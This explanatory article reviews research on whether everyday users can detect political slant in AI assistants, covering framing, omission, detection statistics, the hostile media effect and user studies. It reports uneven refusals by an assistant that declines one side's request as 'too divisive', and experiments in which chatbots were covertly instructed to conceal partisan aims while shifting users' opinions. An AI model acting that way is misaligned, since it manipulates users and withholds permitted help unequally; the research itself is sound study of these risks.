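# Can Ordinary Users Detect Ideological Slant in an AI Assistant They Use Daily?

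## What is ideological slant, and what counts as detecting it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, including questions about politics. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of human writing. Its developer then trained it further, partly on people's judgments of good and bad answers. Political leanings can enter at either stage, often unintentionally, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.

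Ideological slant is a systematic tilt in an assistant's answers toward one political side. The tilt must be systematic because a model's output varies from one run to the next, so even a model with no tilt on average will sometimes give a lopsided answer. Whether daily users can detect a model's slant is a separate question from whether it has one, and the answer depends a good deal on what "slant" and "detect" mean.

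### The forms slant takes

The plainest form of slant is a political opinion that the assistant states as its own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists this among the three most common kinds of bias in the company's models, along with lopsided coverage and language that amplifies a user's charged wording.

Framing is subtler, working through word choice, emphasis and tone without needing to state an opinion. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models describe international conflicts, gives the example of "collateral damage" versus "civilian casualties". The order of clauses can also frame a subject. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the hypothetical example of a sentence about a speech that was well received and also contained controversial claims. Whichever fact comes last affects the impression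 the whole sentence gives.

An assistant can also slant an answer by what it includes and omits. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that a writer can mislead using only true statements, and that even very biased news outlets rarely lie outright. Users therefore can't detect this kind of slant by fact-checking each sentence.

When an assistant searches the web, selection includes its choice of sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews audits of ordinary search engines, which suggest that Google tends to show more left-leaning outlets. An assistant built on a search engine could inherit that slant or add its own. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers from an AI service and found that none cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely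 used news source. The omission doesn't prove a political slant, but nobody would have noticed the pattern from a single answer.

Finally, an assistant may refuse a request from one side while granting a similar request from the other. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to criticize Christianity, it gave a long list of harms. When they made the same request about Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered something narrower.

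The invented example below shows each form using the question of whether a city should raise its minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour. The slanted versions all lean left, but right-leaning ones would be just as easy to write.

| Form | Without slant | With slant |
|---|---|---|
| Stated position | "People disagree on this, mainly over how many jobs it would cost." | "Yes, the city should raise it." |
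| Framing | "The lowest-paid workers would earn $3 an hour more, and employers would pay it." | "Struggling workers would finally get a wage they can live on." |
| Selection and omission | "The city's study expects raises for 9,000 workers and 400 fewer jobs." | "The city's study expects raises for 9,000 workers." |
| Choice of sources | Cites a trade union and the chamber of commerce | Cites two trade unions |
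| Uneven refusals | Will draft a speech for the rise or a speech against it | Drafts the speech for it, and declines the other as "too divisive" |

A reader can recognize only the stated position from the answer alone. Spotting the omission requires already knowing about the 400 jobs, and spotting the refusal requires making both requests, which few people have any reason to do. Phan and colleagues make the general point that each of these moves is defensible on its own, and that the pattern shows only across many answers.

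### Noticing a slant, naming it, and noticing its effect

Studies of whether people can detect slant often treat three abilities as one: noticing that an answer or assistant is slanted, identifying the side it favours, and noticing that it has changed one's own opinion.

A person can have any of these without the others. Someone may sense that an answer is full of loaded language and still guess the wrong side, especially a partisan who expects hostility. Experts treat detecting slant and identifying its direction as separate steps. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a rating system that first applies a set of rules to decide whether an answer meets "approximate neutrality", then analyzes only the answers that fail to see whether they lean left or right. The two judgments also have different chance levels. If a survey offers only "left" and "right", random guessing gets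 the direction right half the time, so 60% correct is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

Noticing an effect on oneself is harder than either, because users know what they think after a conversation but not what they would have thought without it. Researchers estimate the effect by measuring opinions before and after and comparing the change with that of a control group, which a user at home doesn't have. Spotting a slant also doesn't guarantee protection from it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants who recognized a chatbot's bias moved toward its side about as much as those who did not.

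A change in a user's opinion is not evidence that the assistant is slanted. Stray argues that if one side has better facts and arguments, those should persuade people, and that an AI trained never to change anyone's opinion would have to hide good arguments or lie.

### What to check a judgment against

If a user says an assistant leans left, checking that claim requires an independent standard for which answers are slanted, and there is no obvious one. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its own bias test, it acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Researchers have used at least five standards, each based on a different idea of neutrality.

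In studies with **a known manipulation**, the experimenter builds the slant. One group talks to a chatbot with hidden instructions to favour liberals or conservatives, and another talks to the same chatbot without them. Researchers know which version got the instructions without having to define neutrality, but the design assumes that the version without them is neutral. In the experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, the "neutral" chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support, so a participant who called it biased may have been right. The design therefore shows only that one version leans more than the other. It also tests only the strength of slant the experimenter chose, which is probably greater than what most people encounter in a commercial product.

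Researchers can test whether users detect slant by comparing their answers with the labels of trained people who mark the slanted passages. This assumes that neutrality is a matter of professional standards and that professionals agree on them, but they agree only in part. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026), three experienced annotators marked biased words in short news statements. Their agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All three picked the same 119 words, and they settled another 97 by discussion.

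Written rules can help people agree in their judgments. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set standards for AI news answers. Revising the guidelines raised specialists' agreement on how to classify the sources an answer cited from 0.74 to 0.82. Classifying a source is easier than judging neutrality, though, and much depends on which rules the experts write. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 ordinary American readers were given different textbook definitions of bias and rated articles from the same pool. For bias in language, the average rating ranged from 2.97 to 3.77 on a six-point scale depending on the definition. For political bias, the definition made a difference of at most 0.19 points, and agreement among readers who shared a definition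 was 0.56, far higher than for the other kinds of bias in the study. People therefore seem to share a rough notion of political slant, but they can still disagree a good deal about any particular article.

One view defines bias as inconsistency across mirrored questions, which are two requests that are identical except for a swap of the political side. Phan and colleagues give the example of someone who hates cats but dislikes all other animals just as much, and so has no bias against cats in particular. Their test pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asks the model to argue for and against each. The test assumes that the paired subjects are counterparts and deserve the same treatment. Where the evidence favours one side, equal treatment is itself a distortion, the "both-sidesism" that Fisher, Appel and colleagues warn about. A model can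 also pass by hedging on everything, so Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately from tone.

Deciding whether two answers match also requires a judge, usually an AI judge, which is a language model that rates another model's answers. AI judges can disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers that Claude and GPT-5 judged differently, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether the answers had comparable substance and presentation.

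*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from the opposing camps on an issue while keeping their approval equal. In a test with 7,434 Americans, GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.72 for approval from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers with one paragraph for each side scored 0.69 and 0.68, respectively.

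By this standard, an answer is neutral if people who disagree both accept it. That is a reasonable goal for a developer, but an awkward way to test whether users can detect slant, because the standard consists of users' own perceptions. It can show that one person's rating differs from everyone else's, but if both sides overlook the same omission, the answer still counts as neutral. Disapproval also doesn't always mean that a rater has found slant. On some issues, approval dropped sharply because raters objected to any answer that gave the other side a paragraph.

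Slant can be defined as **distance from party positions**, which researchers measure by putting survey or quiz questions to a model and seeing whose answers it matches. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 models on questions from American opinion surveys and found that most leaned left or center-left. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models three online ideology quizzes. One of these, the Political Compass, placed 96.3% of them in its left-libertarian quarter.

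The assumption that a quiz's midpoint is neutral is hard to defend because moderates hold political positions too, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues observe. The quizzes also don't all measure the same things. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the economic scales lined up closely (correlations above 0.9), but the Political Compass's social scale had almost no correlation (0.03) with another quiz's scale for attitudes to authority. The larger problem for detecting slant is that quizzes measure little beyond stated positions. A model could score in the exact center and still favor one side in how it frames issues, what it omits and what it refuses to do.

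Whether a user who thinks ChatGPT is slanted looks right can depend on which of these standards is applied. OpenAI had an AI judge grade single answers against the company's own standards, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. Phan and colleagues compared answers in pairs and gave GPT-5.5 38% for consistency of tone, where 100% would be perfect. The two results don't strictly conflict, because OpenAI tested earlier models and its figure covers all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, while Phan and colleagues deliberately asked for one-sided arguments.

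### Hit rates, false alarms and d′

Suppose there is an agreed standard for what counts as slanted. The hit rate is then the share of slanted cases that people call slanted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unslanted cases that they also call slanted. The hit rate gets most of the attention, but it means very little alone, because a person who calls everything slanted has a hit rate of 100%.

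In the experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 54% of participants spotted the partisan chatbot. How good that result is depends on how many people also call a neutral chatbot partisan.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). The idea is that every answer leaves a reader with some impression of how slanted it is, and that the reader says "biased" when the impression passes a personal threshold. Impressions vary, so slanted and unslanted answers each produce a bell curve of them. d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations (it assumes the curves are equally wide). A suspicious reader has a low threshold, which raises hits and false alarms together and leaves the distance between the curves where it was. The formula is

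d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. Here is the 54% hit rate with three possible false-alarm rates. The last column gives the share of correct judgments if half of all cases are slanted.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit) − z(false alarm) | d′ | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
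| 54% | 54% | 0.10 − 0.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 54% | 30% | 0.10 − (−0.52) | 0.62 | 62% |
| 54% | 10% | 0.10 − (−1.28) | 1.38 | 72% |

In the top row, people call the neutral chatbot biased exactly as often as the partisan one, so they can't tell the two apart. In the bottom row, they miss almost half the slant, but when they say "biased" they are usually right. Fisher, Feng and colleagues were interested only in misses and left the control group's answers out of their detection measure, so the 54% alone is compatible with any of the three rows.

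A higher hit rate needn't mean better detection, either. Readers who flag 80% of slanted answers but also 59% of unslanted ones have a d′ of about 0.62, the same as in the middle row. Conversely, Hinterreiter's participants found only 32% of the words the experts had marked, yet their average d′ was 1.08 because they rarely marked words the experts hadn't.

When each participant uses only one version of a chatbot, the hits and false alarms come from different people, so d′ describes the group rather than any individual. d′ will also be too low if the "neutral" version has a mild lean of its own, because the calculation then counts some correct judgments of bias as false alarms.

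## How well do readers detect slant in the news?

Researchers have tested news readers for decades longer than chatbot users, and news makes a simpler test because everyone can read the same text. In most of these studies, readers say how biased a text seems. In Hinterreiter's July 2026 study, the source of the d′ of 1.08 mentioned above, they also had to point to the bias.

### Finding the loaded words

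The team recruited 241 Americans online and included 214 in the final analysis. Participants first got a short explanation of linguistic bias, or slant that comes from word choice, with examples. They then read nine statements of 40 to 70 words, taken from news articles about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Six groups each saw a different visual aid with the statements, and a control group saw none. Everyone then read six new statements about abortion, without the aids, and clicked on each word they considered biased. The researchers compared the clicks with a list of biased words that three experienced annotators had agreed on.

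Across all the groups, participants clicked on 32% of the words on the list. Computer scientists call this share recall, and it is the same thing as the hit rate. Of the words that participants did click, 76% were on the list, a share known as precision. Either number is easy to inflate at the expense of the other. Someone who clicks a single glaring word gets perfect precision and dreadful recall, and someone who clicks every word gets the reverse. The F1 score combines the two:

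F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and sits closer to the lower of the two numbers. The mean in this study was 0.474. (Putting the two averages into the formula gives 0.45. The difference presumably arises because the team averaged individual scores.)

A cautious person can often raise their F1 by clicking more, without getting better at telling biased words from plain ones. This is why the team also reported d′, which measures that ability separately from the willingness to click. With a hit rate of 32%, a d′ of 1.08 corresponds to clicking about 6% of the words the experts had not marked as biased. So these readers did much better than chance but were reluctant to call a word biased.

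The control group is the closest match to an ordinary reader. Its members knew they were looking for bias and had just read a definition of it, but they still missed three quarters of the loaded words (recall 0.25, precision 0.77, d′ 0.96). Someone scrolling through the news has neither advantage and would probably do worse. The researchers also excluded 12 people who had marked no words despite rating statements as biased. Counting them would lower the overall recall to about 30%.

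However, readers can notice that a statement is slanted without finding every loaded word, and one may be enough. Participants also rated how biased each statement was as a whole, and these ratings rose with the share of words that the experts had marked. People were worse at telling biased words from plain ones in the most heavily biased statements, yet they rated those statements as more biased. They seem to have noticed the slant without being able to say exactly where it was.

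The readers were probably responding partly to emotion, since ratings of how biased a statement was correlated at 0.71 with ratings of how emotional it was. Emotion is a reasonable cue to bias in news about abortion, where the two often go together. It would be much less useful for detecting slant in calm writing, which is what AI assistants usually produce.

### How far to trust the experts' list

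The expert annotators agreed only modestly with each other (an alpha of 0.47, or 0.61 between the two most experienced), so some of the participants' "errors" are really disagreements. For example, one statement included the phrase "Team Blue made a risky bet on abortion rights." All three annotators marked the first six words, and one of them also marked "on abortion rights". The study counted three false alarms for a participant who clicked on those last three words, even though one of the three annotators had marked them too.

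This noise makes careful readers look worse than they are, but it can't explain a recall of 32%. Even if the final list included all 97 words that only two annotators marked at first and the 119 that all three marked, the average annotator would still have found 85% of it before any discussion. The comparison favors the annotators because the list came from their own marks, but the gap is still very large.

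Another problem is that the three annotators were researchers working from the same guidelines. If they all overlooked the same kind of slant, it never reached the list, and a participant who spotted it lost points. The list also covers only wording, so a statement that left out an important fact in plain language would count as unbiased.

### What helped, and what the reader's politics did

Two of the six aids improved detection after they were removed. One shaded the biased words in grey. People who had seen this highlighting found 37% of the biased words in the new statements, compared with 25% in the control group. Their precision also rose, from 0.77 to 0.82. Adjusted for differences between participants, the gain in d′ was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.46).

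The other was a gauge, labelled "low", "medium" and "high", that filled up according to the share of biased words. It raised recall to 38% and barely changed precision, but the gain in d′ (0.14) was too small to distinguish from chance. Hinterreiter's team concludes that people learned how much bias to expect when they used the gauge, and what bias looks like when they saw the highlighting. That may be right, but with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gain in d′.

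A plain bar showing the same percentage without the labels did not improve detection. It also made people rate statements as about half a point less biased on a six-point scale, perhaps because a bar only a third full looks reassuring.

Liberals and conservatives did worse on statements that matched their own politics. Their d′ was about 0.1 lower on those statements than on others, a difference less than half the size of the gain from highlighting. The study's model uses moderates as its baseline, and their d′ was 0.18 higher on centrist statements than on others. The corresponding difference was 0.29 lower for liberals on liberal statements and 0.28 lower for conservatives on conservative ones. The researchers suggest that familiar phrasing reads as natural. Their sample leaned liberal, so the estimate for conservatives rests on fewer people.

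### The hostile media effect

People may overlook slant that they agree with, yet see balanced coverage as biased against them. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports the best-known experiment on news bias. People on opposite sides of a conflict watched the same television coverage, and each side thought that it favored the other.

The coverage concerned the massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut in September 1982, and how far Israel was responsible for it. The participants were 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as mixed or neutral. They all watched the same 36 minutes of American network news and rated it from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favor). The pro-Israeli students gave it an average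 of 2.9, the pro-Arab students 6.7, and the neutral students 3.8.

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms, one of which concerns what people count as fair. A partisan believes that most of the good evidence supports one side, so a report that gives both sides equal weight looks distorted. Two partisans could therefore agree completely about what a program contained and still disagree about whether it was fair.

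The other mechanism is a difference in what people see or remember. The pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favorable and 26% unfavorable, while the pro-Israeli students, who watched the same tape, reported 16% and 57%. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. The two groups still disagreed about fairness when the researchers statistically controlled for what people thought the programs contained, so both mechanisms seem to contribute.

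The two camps can't both have been right about the direction of the slant, but one of them might have been. The researchers acknowledge that they had no objective measure of fairness. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli camp, which could mean that the coverage tilted against Israel, or that American students who called themselves neutral leaned towards Israel. Neutral students who considered themselves well informed gave ratings about halfway between the two camps.

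In both the pro-Israeli and pro-Arab camps, students who rated their own knowledge higher saw more hostility in the programs, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.41 respectively. They may have known more facts that the programs left out. But they were also more emotionally involved, and self-rated knowledge and involvement were so closely correlated (0.74) that the study can't really separate their effects.

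The effect doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Among those who did see favoritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles, and found no general tendency to see them as biased against their own candidate. They attributed this to the participants' weak feelings about a contest that was already over.

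Krismer's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), combined 46 results from 23 studies, all experiments in which opposing camps judged the same material on a scale from bias for one side to bias for the other. On average, the camps' ratings were 0.67 standard deviations apart (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If you pick one person at random from each camp, there is roughly a 68% chance that each will see the coverage as more hostile to their own side than the other person does, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

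The gap in the Beirut experiment is more than 2 on the same scale, so the most famous result is far from typical. An earlier meta-analysis of 34 studies found an average equivalent to about 0.62. Krismer criticizes that meta-analysis for its statistics and for combining different kinds of study, but the two estimates are close.

When coverage really is slanted, as some of it was in these experiments, opposing camps often agree on which way it leans, but the side it leans against sees more slant. Researchers call this the relative hostile media effect. It suggests that partisans respond to the content as well as to their own loyalties.

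### Why people miss friendly slant and see hostile slant in balanced news

These findings conflict only if spotting bias is a single ability. Readers' judgments depend on both their sensitivity to slant (d′) and their readiness to say "biased", which can differ between the two political directions. A reader may need little evidence to call a text biased against their side but much more to call it biased in their favor.

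In this invented example, readers see text that leans towards their side, text that is balanced, and text that leans against them. Each kind is one standard deviation from the next (d′ = 1). A reader calls a text slanted when it seems more than one standard deviation away from what they consider balanced. The first reader judges the balance point correctly. The second places it half a standard deviation towards their own side, so a truly balanced text looks slightly hostile to them.

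| Text | Correct center: says "leans my way" | Correct center: says "leans against me" | Shifted center: says "leans my way" | Shifted center: says "leans against me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans the reader's way | 50% | 2% | 31% | 7% |
| Balanced | 16% | 16% | 7% | 31% |
| Leans against the reader | 2% | 50% | 1% | 69% |

The two readers are equally good at telling the texts apart, but the second recognizes friendly slant only 31% of the time and calls balanced text hostile 31% of the time. One modest shift is enough to produce both the failure to notice friendly slant and the hostile media effect. A reader from the opposing camp with a shift of the same size would make the opposite mistakes about the same balanced article.

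In the table, the second reader is 2.2 times as likely to say that a text leans against them when it is hostile as when it is balanced (69% versus 31%). They are about 4.6 times as likely to say that a text leans their way when it is favorable as when it is balanced (31% versus 7%). A reader's report that coverage favors their own side is therefore stronger evidence of slant than a complaint that it leans against them, at least if their sense of balance is shifted in the usual direction.

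There is some evidence that readiness to see bias depends on more than the text. In a national survey, Eveland and Shah (2003) linked it to talking about politics with like-minded people. Nieman Lab describes an experiment by a researcher named Reid in which people saw slightly less bias if they had first thought about America versus the rest of the world. Thinking about their nationality rather than their party can't have made them better at detecting slant, so it presumably changed what they were prepared to object to.

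Open-mindedness doesn't seem to offer much protection either. *Who thinks the media is hostile*, a 2024 study of how people viewed media coverage of immigrants, found no robust link between seeing bias and either dogmatism or intellectual humility. The extremity of people's negative attitudes mattered more.

Hinterreiter's participants also seem to have been a little worse at telling biased words from plain ones when statements matched their politics. Their d′ was slightly lower on those statements, and a shifted center alone would have left it unchanged. The example also doesn't predict the results for liberals in that study, who rated liberal statements as somewhat more biased overall than other statements but were worse at finding the biased words in them. They may have known in a general way that their own side's writing was loaded without being able to pick out the loaded words.

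### How much comes from the name of the outlet?

News usually carries its publisher's name, and many readers already have a view about which way that outlet leans. Researchers can find out how much the name matters by keeping a story the same and changing its label.

Good Authority's *"Fair and Balanced" Perceptions of TV News Coverage* (2008) describes an experiment by the political scientist Joel Turner. Turner took five stories from CNN and Fox News. He told some students that the stories came from CNN and others that they came from Fox, and he did not tell a control group the source. Students who thought they were watching CNN rated the stories as more liberal than the control group did, and those who thought they were watching Fox rated the same stories as more conservative. The CNN label affected conservatives most, and the Fox label affected liberals most.

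Readers can judge slant by an outlet's label even when the text came from a different outlet. *Issue Bias*, a paper on media coverage of elections, summarizes an experiment by Baum and Gussin in which liberals found a conservative bias in outlets they considered conservative, even when the content came from an outlet they considered liberal. Conservatives did the reverse. The wrong label thus caused false alarms, in the sense used above, in a predictable direction.

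Swapping labels shows that a name can change a judgment, but not how much an accurate name matters. To measure that, researchers can show people real articles with the outlet either visible or hidden. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2018) invited 25,000 members of a survey panel to a purpose-built news site, where 3,432 rated the trustworthiness of articles. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021) repeated the exercise during the 2020 presidential campaign with 1,550 users, who gave 27,623 ratings to articles from 11 outlets. For users who couldn't see the source, the site also removed the outlet's name from each article's text.

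The table shows the gap in star ratings between articles from outlets on the reader's own side and those from outlets on the other side. The scale went up to five stars in both years.

| Readers | Outlet shown | Outlet hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, 2017 | 2.41 | 1.04 |
| Republicans, 2017 | 1.56 | 0.53 |
| Democrats, 2020 | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| Republicans, 2020 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Hiding the outlet's name removed more than half of the gap in every row. For partisans as a whole in 2020, the gap fell from 1.37 stars to 0.51, so about 63% of the original gap came from knowing the source. Nearly all of that effect was hostility to the other side. Articles from opposing outlets averaged 3.63 stars with the name hidden and 2.83 with it showing, while articles from friendly outlets stayed at about 4.2 either way.

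The gap that remained suggests readers could detect something from the text alone, whether slant, choice of subject or quality. In 2020 this was true mainly of Democrats, since Republicans' remaining gap of 0.08 was too small to distinguish from zero. But Republicans had a clear gap with the names hidden in 2017, when the site used a different set of outlets, so the 2020 result doesn't show that they can't tell the difference.

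These ratings measure trust or quality, and slant is only one reason to give an article a low score. People also chose which articles to open, and the 2020 users were volunteers recruited through an open campaign. The 63% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of partisan distrust that comes from the label, and it doesn't measure how much of perceived slant comes from the label.

Other experiments have found that the text matters more. Kaufhold (2024) showed 1,332 Americans, mostly partisans, news sources and content from Fox News and MSNBC. Partisans found the other side's content hostile, but not the outlets. Pew Research Center attributed claims to different outlets and asked people whether the claims were factual. Republicans and Democrats were both more likely to call a claim factual if it appealed to their own side, whichever outlet's name was attached. Pew's respondents were judging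 facts rather than slant, but they showed the same preference for congenial content.

These results may differ because labels matter most when the text gives few clues to its slant. Turner used ordinary news stories, whereas Kaufhold used openly partisan material, whose slant viewers hardly need a logo to recognize. None of these experiments varied both the strength of the slant and the label, so this explanation is still a guess.

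Outlets differ in slant, so it is reasonable for readers to consider the outlet's name. A name they have learned from hundreds of stories may be a better guide to slant than a few paragraphs of text. But it doesn't help them see the slant in the text. One of Hinterreiter's six aids showed the political leaning of the outlet behind each statement, and people who had seen it were no better at finding biased words afterwards than the control group (their average d′ was 1.00, compared with 0.96). Someone who uses the same AI assistant every day sees all its answers under one name, so they can't compare them with unlabeled answers to tell how much the name affects their judgment.

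## How often do people notice that a chatbot has been made partisan?

In most of the news studies, nobody could say for certain which readers were right. Researchers who set a chatbot's slant themselves, as Fisher, Feng and colleagues did, know which users are right. Judging their 54% hit rate still requires knowing what participants had to notice and how many users of the neutral chatbot also called it biased.

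### Who called the chatbot biased

The team recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly gave each person one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations older than GPT-5.5. The researchers attached hidden text to every message instructing the chatbot to respond as "a radical left US Democrat", "a radical right US Republican" or "a neutral US citizen".

Participants used their chatbot for two tasks. In the opinion task, they learned about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) and the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against wildlife trafficking), and gave their opinions before and after. In the budget task, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and veterans. The chatbot commented on their first draft, and they could discuss it before submitting a final version.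 They had to send at least three messages each time, and sent about five on average.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the AI models "were biased in any way". Of the 188 people who had used a partisan chatbot, 101 answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The researchers didn't ask which way, so participants counted as having detected the bias even if they thought the conservative chatbot leaned left or was biased about something other than politics. Therefore, at most 54% noticed the political slant and could have named its side.

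Of the 111 people who used the neutral chatbot, 17 called it biased. The paper doesn't report this number, but it can be calculated from the appendix, where tables divide all 299 participants by whether they answered the bias question correctly. For the neutral chatbot, the correct answer was "no". Of the 195 correct answers, 101 came from the partisan groups, so the other 94 came from the neutral group.

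| Chatbot | Called it biased | Did not | Share who called it biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 101 | 87 | 54% |
| Neutral | 17 | 94 | 15% |

This gives a d′ of about 1.1, with a margin of error from roughly 0.8 to 1.5, so these participants did detect some of the bias. They were 3.5 times as likely to call a partisan chatbot biased as they were a neutral one. If half of all chatbots were partisan, about 69% of the participants' judgments would be right.

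A false-alarm rate of 15% is not especially high for a question people answer from memory. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the control group said they had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI, although the researchers had shown them none. Almost all of them knew they were talking to an AI, so they may have assumed there had been a label.

By the same arithmetic, the 17 were 7 of 57 Republicans and 10 of 54 Democrats. If they had noticed the neutral chatbot's mild liberal lean, Republicans would probably have complained more than Democrats. There is no sign of that here, though the numbers are too small to rule out that they noticed.

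### Framing carried the slant

The hidden instructions also told the partisan chatbots to conceal their politics, avoid words such as "Republican" or "conservative", avoid speaking in the first person, and keep their answers short. The researchers tried several versions of the instructions and checked how subtle the results were. They preferred "radical" to "far right" partly because it hid the bias better.

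The underlying positions were extreme, but participants had to detect them in discreet language. When the team gave the three versions the Political Compass quiz, the neutral one declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

To find out how the slant came through, the team had GPT-4 label the budget conversations for 23 persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority. The three versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in how often they used each technique (p = 0.07), and a second, longer list of techniques gave the same result. GPT-4 also labelled the framing, meaning which aspects of the budget the chatbot emphasized, and this differed significantly between the versions (p ≤ 0.001). The conservative chatbot talked about "the safety of our citizens", while the liberal one talked about "a more equitable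 society".

This contrast calls for caution. A p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that the techniques were the same. People checked GPT-4's labels in 5% of the conversations and, for the techniques, judged only whether the labels were reasonable, not whether any were missing. The difference in framing was also almost inevitable, because the instructions specified which parts of the budget each chatbot should favor. For example, a chatbot instructed to favor police funding would naturally talk about safety.

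Still, the result helps explain why almost half of the participants missed the bias. The neutral chatbot used about as much pushy rhetoric as the partisan versions, so watching for it would not have helped. The partisan versions differed in which considerations they raised, but a participant who saw only one version had nothing to compare it with.

In one published conversation, a Republican who supported wider use of multifamily zoning, which allows apartment buildings, told the conservative chatbot that the policy would help people who can't afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed, then brought up overcrowding, traffic and property values. The participant replied that expensive buildings might cause fewer problems. The chatbot agreed with that too, then gave more objections, which it attributed to "opponents". The participant thanked it for making "some great points" and went from agreeing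 with the policy to strongly disagreeing. Real opponents do make those objections, and a balanced answer would have included them, so the slant was in how much space the chatbot gave them.

Framing can shift opinions even without a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw AI summaries that emphasized either the benefits or the harms of four publicly debated topics. Their attitudes were closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary, and the shift was larger when the summary appeared at the top of the page.

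Framing also seems to affect how biased a text looks. In one experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), an AI model changed the language of news items to make them less biased, which made no difference to human readers. In a second, it reframed the substance, which changed how conservatives responded. All six language models used to simulate readers had wrongly predicted that the change in language would have an effect. These results fit the earlier finding that people can sense slant without picking out the loaded words, and they suggest that humans may not notice everything an AI judge notices.

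### Did noticing the bias protect people?

As mentioned earlier, Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias reduced its effect. But the test behind this finding is weak.

One weakness is the small sample. The researchers chose its size to detect differences between the three chatbots, with about 50 people for each combination of chatbot and party. Splitting those groups by who noticed the bias leaves about 25 people in each, and the researchers acknowledge that they could easily have missed a real difference.

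Participants answered the bias question after the conversations, so whether they had been persuaded may have affected their answers. Someone the chatbot had won over might see its responses as correct rather than biased. Participants who disliked its views from the start might both notice the bias and resist it. People who noticed the bias therefore differed from the others in ways that randomization did not even out. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the analysis as correlational.

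The regressions in the appendix also can't reliably show whether noticing bias protects people, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. They measure opinion change on a scale from liberal to conservative, with a single term for noticing bias that covers users of both chatbots. Suppose that noticing halves a chatbot's influence. Users of the liberal chatbot who noticed its bias would then end up further right than those who didn't, while users of the conservative chatbot who noticed would end up further left. These differences would largely cancel out, leaving the term near zero even though noticing had helped a great deal. To detect protection, the model would need a separate term for each chatbot. The same objection applies to the paper's more hopeful finding that people who knew more about AI were less affected.

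A better test would randomize whether people believe a chatbot is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) did this by warning some of its 2,144 American participants about bias in ChatGPT. For now, the result from Fisher and colleagues is best read as a failure to find that noticing bias protects people, which is much weaker than evidence that it doesn't.

### Slant that agrees with the user

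The 54% combines people whose chatbot shared their politics with people whose chatbot opposed them. An older experiment separated the two groups (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly configured it to argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

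The researchers made the slant strong on purpose. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested supported the intended side, and only 8% were balanced. People who used the assistant that favored social media were twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

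Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Afterwards, they rated how far they agreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% disagreed when the assistant shared their opinion. When it opposed their opinion, 30% disagreed, but more than half still agreed.

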